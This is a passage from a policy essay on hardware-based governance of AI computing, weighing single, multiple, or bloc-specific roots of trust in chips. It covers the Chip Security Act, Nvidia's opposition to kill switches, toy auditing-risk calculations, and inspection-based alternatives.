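Extending hardware rules to all computers is worth considering because AI does not always need a data centre. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes free tools that run downloaded AI models on consumer hardware, where cloud companies cannot monitor them. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. He also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who argues that controlling AI computing would require total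 control of distributed computing, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best.

Rare faults also matter much more when a rule covers all computers. Suppose a tamper detector wrongly disables one device in 100,000 each year. A data centre with 100,000 chips would lose about one a year and could easily replace it. Across five billion phones and computers, the detector would wrongly disable 50,000 a year, many of them probably after a fall or an ordinary repair.

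### American legislation and Nvidia's objection

The bill closest to these proposals, the Chip Security Act, is much narrower. Introduced in the US Congress in 2025, it would have the Commerce Department require a way of tracking the location or inventory of advanced AI chips sent abroad, to stop smugglers from diverting them to countries such as China. Chipmakers would also have to report suspected diversion. The bill does not cover phones or laptops, and news accounts of it mention no off-switch.

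Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that a House committee approved the bill in 2026. In November, The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had included the measure in its version of the annual defence bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it. By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final version, according to Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The measure was not yet law, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

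The bill does not specify a tracking method, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. In one method, a server at a known location sends the chip a message, which the chip signs and returns. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this for less than $1 million over several years. The result still depends on a root of trust, because anyone who extracted a chip's private key could fake its location, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

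Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, objected to built-in controls in August 2025 (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* calls kill switches single points of failure and "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". The post cites the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption chip that had a built-in way for the government to read messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it. Nvidia contrasted such hardware with optional software that users control.

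Nvidia has a commercial interest in avoiding controls, but it is right that any mechanism that can stop a chip remotely gives attackers a new target. However, this objection applies to a control with a single point of failure, and the same post recommends layers of safeguards so that no one vulnerability can shut down a system. Advocates of several roots of trust could make the same argument. Nvidia's chips already have a root of trust. Ansari describes how the H100 carries keys fixed at manufacture, checks its firmware's signature and can attest to what it is running.

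On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out its processors must use its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies the chips' identity and location for US government audits. Qazinform's *Nvidia tightens global oversight of AI chips amid security concerns* reports that the system covers more than 100,000 processors. The software was previously optional for these companies, but requiring it is still consistent with Nvidia's preference for software over hardwired controls.

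### The argument for several roots

The case for requiring several roots of trust in a rule for all computers has four premises:

1. If every device has the same root, a flaw in it is a worldwide flaw.
2. Hardware takes years to replace, so the flaw would last.
3. Rival states will not trust a root that comes from one supplier.
4. Independent roots reduce all three problems.

### What a worldwide flaw would allow

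A flaw in a universal root of trust would exist in almost every computer, but the harm depends on what the flaw lets an attacker do. If it lets owners forge attestations, most will have no reason to do so. The danger comes from owners who want to break the rules, and it depends on how much computing power they control.

A flaw that lets an outsider stop devices is far more dangerous, because it threatens every owner. Petrie considers an attacker who destroys all copies of the authorizer's keys, so that no chip could get a new licence. He recommends keeping backups in several places and making licences last for days, so that a broken network connection would not stop the chips at once. If the same system controlled every computer, a failure that lasted longer than the licences would also stop the machines the authorizer's engineers needed to fix it.

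The first premise is therefore much stronger for rules that devices enforce than for rules that they only help to verify. Petrie and Aarne note that verification can rely on an enclosure that shows signs of tampering instead of a mechanism that disables the chip, as long as inspectors would notice if anyone tampered with many devices. A shared root carries less risk if it can report on a device but cannot switch it off.

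### How long a flaw would last

Petrie and Aarne estimate that AI chips with built-in guarantee processors would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace chips without them. The estimate includes one to four years to change the leading designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years before older chips are no longer useful for training the most advanced models. Replacing a flawed root of trust built into the chips could take about as long.

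Other computers could take even longer to replace, since an old laptop remains useful for most purposes. If owners retire a fifth of the remaining flawed devices each year, about a third will still be in use after five years and about a tenth after ten. Firmware updates can correct many flaws much sooner, but they cannot change ROM or circuits. Ansari adds that owners may have to replace hardware if someone breaks a cryptographic method built into it.

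Partitioned roots would reduce the number of devices that need replacing but not the time it takes to replace each one. Several roots inside each device would help more, since a two-of-three arrangement keeps working after one root fails. But after that failure, the device would have no spare root, perhaps for as long as it is in use.

An alternative is to make the root replaceable. If it were on a card, as in some of the chip-adjacent designs, an owner could fit a new one without buying a new computer. This would shorten the repair without requiring several designs, but a removable root is also easier for a dishonest owner to bypass.

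### Whom rival states would trust

There is already evidence for the third premise. PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor* reports that after the United States lifted restrictions on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, the Chinese internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a back door. Nvidia denied that it did. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist remote disablement in particular, because it would give the few countries that produce chips power over everyone else.

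But states that distrust one supplier may not need several designs. Petrie and colleagues propose a single open design that every state can examine. States would also have to check that the finished chips matched it, and Petrie recommends taking apart and photographing a random sample. If 1 percent of chips contain an alteration that inspectors can recognise, opening 300 gives them a 95 percent chance of finding at least one altered chip. The chance falls to 26 percent if only one chip in 1,000 is altered. Sampling therefore works best against a back door inserted throughout a production run, which Ansari considers the most serious threat from states. It could easily miss a few hundred altered chips intended for particular buyers.

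If each state used its own root, it would have to take its rivals' word about their devices. Requiring signatures from both sides' roots would solve this verification problem. But if the roots also had to approve each use of a device, each side could shut down the other's computers by withholding approval. Even a threshold arrangement that included neutral countries would let a group of foreign governments do this.

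Ansari calls shared control of training runs speculative and says no prototype exists. He asks, for example, what should happen if a required signer does not respond. If the device treated silence as consent, an attacker could win by blocking messages, but if it treated silence as refusal, every signer would have a veto.

### How independent the roots could be

For the most advanced chips, factories are the hardest thing to diversify. Ansari reports that Taiwan's TSMC dominates production and that only Samsung and Intel also make chips this advanced. Three separately designed roots inside such chips could therefore all come from one factory. A root of trust is small enough to be made as a separate chip in an older factory, which gives designers more factories to choose from, but an attacker can then interfere with the connection between that chip and the main one.

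Every verifier has to be able to read every device's attestation, so separate root designs would also depend on a shared standard format unless verifiers understood several. With five formats and 1,000 verifiers, programmers would have to write support for 5,000 pairings of format and verifier. With a common format, they would need only 1,005 implementations, one for each root design and each verifier.

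The format can then become a common cause of failure. Verifiers would be tempted to use the same free program to read it, much as Geer said nearly everyone had relied on one ASN.1 compiler. That program would receive data from attacker-controlled devices, so a flaw in it could let attackers deceive or take over any verifier that used it, however different the roots were. A rule requiring several roots would therefore also need to require several independently written programs for reading the format.

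### A toy case of divided auditing

More designs also take more work to check. The numbers in this toy case are invented, but they show how much the division of that work can matter. Suppose the chance that a root of trust has a serious flaw is

0.5 × e^(−effort),

where effort is the amount of auditing it receives. A design that nobody audits has a 50 percent chance of being flawed, and each unit of effort cuts the chance by about 63 percent. Auditors have three units of effort in total and divide them equally among the designs.

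| Number of designs | Chance that any given design is flawed | Chance that all are flawed | Chance that at least one is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Two | 11% | 1.2% | 21% |
| Three | 18% | 0.6% | 46% |

Dividing the effort among three designs cuts the risk to a quarter if an attacker has to defeat all three, but raises it about 18-fold if defeating any one is enough. Requiring any two of the three roots also does worse than a single root here, because the chance that at least two are flawed is 8.9 percent, compared with 2.5 percent for the single root. To match the single root under this two-of-three arrangement, the three designs would need about five units of effort in total.

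If the three designs share a tenth of their risk, as in the earlier examples, the chance that all are flawed rises from 0.6 to 2.3 percent, which is only slightly lower than the chance that one well-audited design is flawed.

These results would change if some flaws escaped every audit. Suppose 1 percentage point of each design's risk always remains, and auditing reduces only the other 49. With ten units of effort, one design still has a 1 percent chance of being flawed. If three designs share that effort, the chance that at least two are flawed is 0.2 percent. Several roots are therefore most useful once auditors have removed nearly all the risk they can from one. A government with a small budget would do better to spend it on a single design.

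### When a third of the world's computing is enough

Partitioned roots have a more basic problem. Suppose three groups of devices each have their own root and a third of the world's computing power, and a flawed root lets an attacker use every device in its group for something forbidden. If the audit is divided as before, the risk depends on how much computing power the forbidden use needs.

| Share of the world's computing power needed | One universal root | Three partitioned roots |
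|---|---|---|
| Up to one third | 2.5% | 46% |
| More than one third, up to two thirds | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| More than two thirds | 2.5% | 0.6% |

If an attacker needs only a third of the world's computing power, partitioning fails, because one flawed root is enough. More money for auditing would not solve this. Even if each design received the full three units of effort, the chance that at least one was flawed would be 7.3 percent, nearly three times the risk with a universal root.

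The uses that cause concern need far fewer than a third of all chips. O'Gara and colleagues say the most advanced training typically uses more than 100,000 H100 chips, and Petrie designed his off-switch to prevent unauthorized use of as few as 10,000 chips. Partitioning could still limit an attack that tried to shut down all computers, since the harm grows with the number affected.

The groups would also be unequal if they followed national borders. Gomes cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's performance in clusters of GPUs, the processors that do most AI work, and China has about 15 percent. Only a flaw in the American root would expose enough capacity for a use that needs a third of the world total, and partitioning would give no protection against that flaw.

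### Costs for owners and repairers

Each extra root is another part that can fail. Suppose a root's hardware fails in one device in 10,000 each year. If five billion devices had one root each, about 500,000 would stop working each year. If each device had three roots and needed approval from all of them, about 1.5 million would stop. Requiring approval from only two of the three would prevent nearly all these failures, but every device would still need all three parts.

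Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that AI data centres could tolerate an extra cost of 1 to 2 percent in ordinary circumstances, 5 percent if regulations demanded it and 20 percent with strong political support. An extra 5 percent on a $500 phone is $25, or $25 billion for a billion phones. The $25 would have to pay for every root in the phone and the phone's share of the auditing.

Repair can also take longer when the flaw is in a standard that several teams follow. All of them have to finish their fixes before anyone announces the flaw, because publishing one team's fix would show attackers how to exploit the other teams' products. If three teams' repair times are independent and exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 days, the slowest team takes 55 days on average.

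Someone would also have to draw up a list of acceptable roots, and a small chipmaker might not be able to afford certification. The 2003 report warned that trusted computing could shut out competitors, and the same warning would apply to this list. A rule meant to increase diversity could protect the three companies whose roots were on the list.

### Four positions

People who accept all these facts can still reasonably disagree about the remedy, because they may fear different failures.

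| Position | What a verifier relies on | Failure to fear most |
|---|---|---|
| One open, heavily audited root | One design that everyone has examined | A flaw that the audits missed |
| Several roots in each device | Agreement among roots in the same device | A hidden shared cause, or frequent outages |
| A root for each bloc, with mutual recognition | The word of the bloc that certified the device | A bloc that signs false reports |
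| No universal root | Separate kinds of evidence | Activity too small for anyone to notice |

A single open root of trust is closest to what Petrie and colleagues propose. It makes the best use of a limited audit budget and gives every verifier the same format to read. It is also easier to justify if the root only reports on a device, because a flaw would then not let anyone stop the world's computers. The Caliptra flaw of August 2026 got past open review and paid audits, which is a reason for caution. A government that chose a single root would need a way to replace it quickly if it failed, and would have little protection until the replacement was in place.

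Putting several roots in each device would protect best against an undiscovered flaw, provided the roots were independent and each had been thoroughly audited. The case for requiring them is strongest when a rule can switch devices off, because with a threshold arrangement no single stolen or lost key could shut down every computer. But this is the most expensive option, and the arrangement has not been tested on anything like billions of devices. Data centres would be a better place to start, because they have staff who can investigate when two roots give conflicting results.

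A separate root for each bloc would probably be the easiest option for governments to accept. Each bloc would control the root in its own computers, and mutual recognition would let devices from one bloc work with services in another. This could be adequate for domestic rules, since a government has no reason to deceive itself, but it is the weakest arrangement for a treaty because the party under suspicion also signs the evidence.

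People who oppose a universal root of trust would rely on methods that have little hardware in common. Scher and Thiergart describe inspections, tracking of chips from the factory, interviews and whistleblower programmes. Ansari considers inspections deployable now but thinks flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) and off-switches still need research. A flaw in one method need not affect the others, just as a fault in a nuclear reactor's control rods need not prevent boron from shutting it down. If inspections, chip records and whistleblowers each had an independent 60 percent chance of revealing a secret training run, there would be about a 94 percent chance that at least one would reveal it.

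False alarms would add up too. If each method wrongly raises suspicion 5 percent of the time, at least one will do so 14 percent of the time. But the usual response would be another inspection, which does much less harm than disabling an honest owner's computer.

For large data centres, this last position looks the most practical at present, and hardware attestations could provide further evidence. However, inspections take a lot of labour, and Scher and Thiergart warn that even fairly small data centres may need monitoring as distributed training improves. If a dangerous use of AI needed only a laptop, governments could not inspect billions of homes and would have to rely on other measures, such as the legal liability that Gomes discusses for those who deploy modified models.
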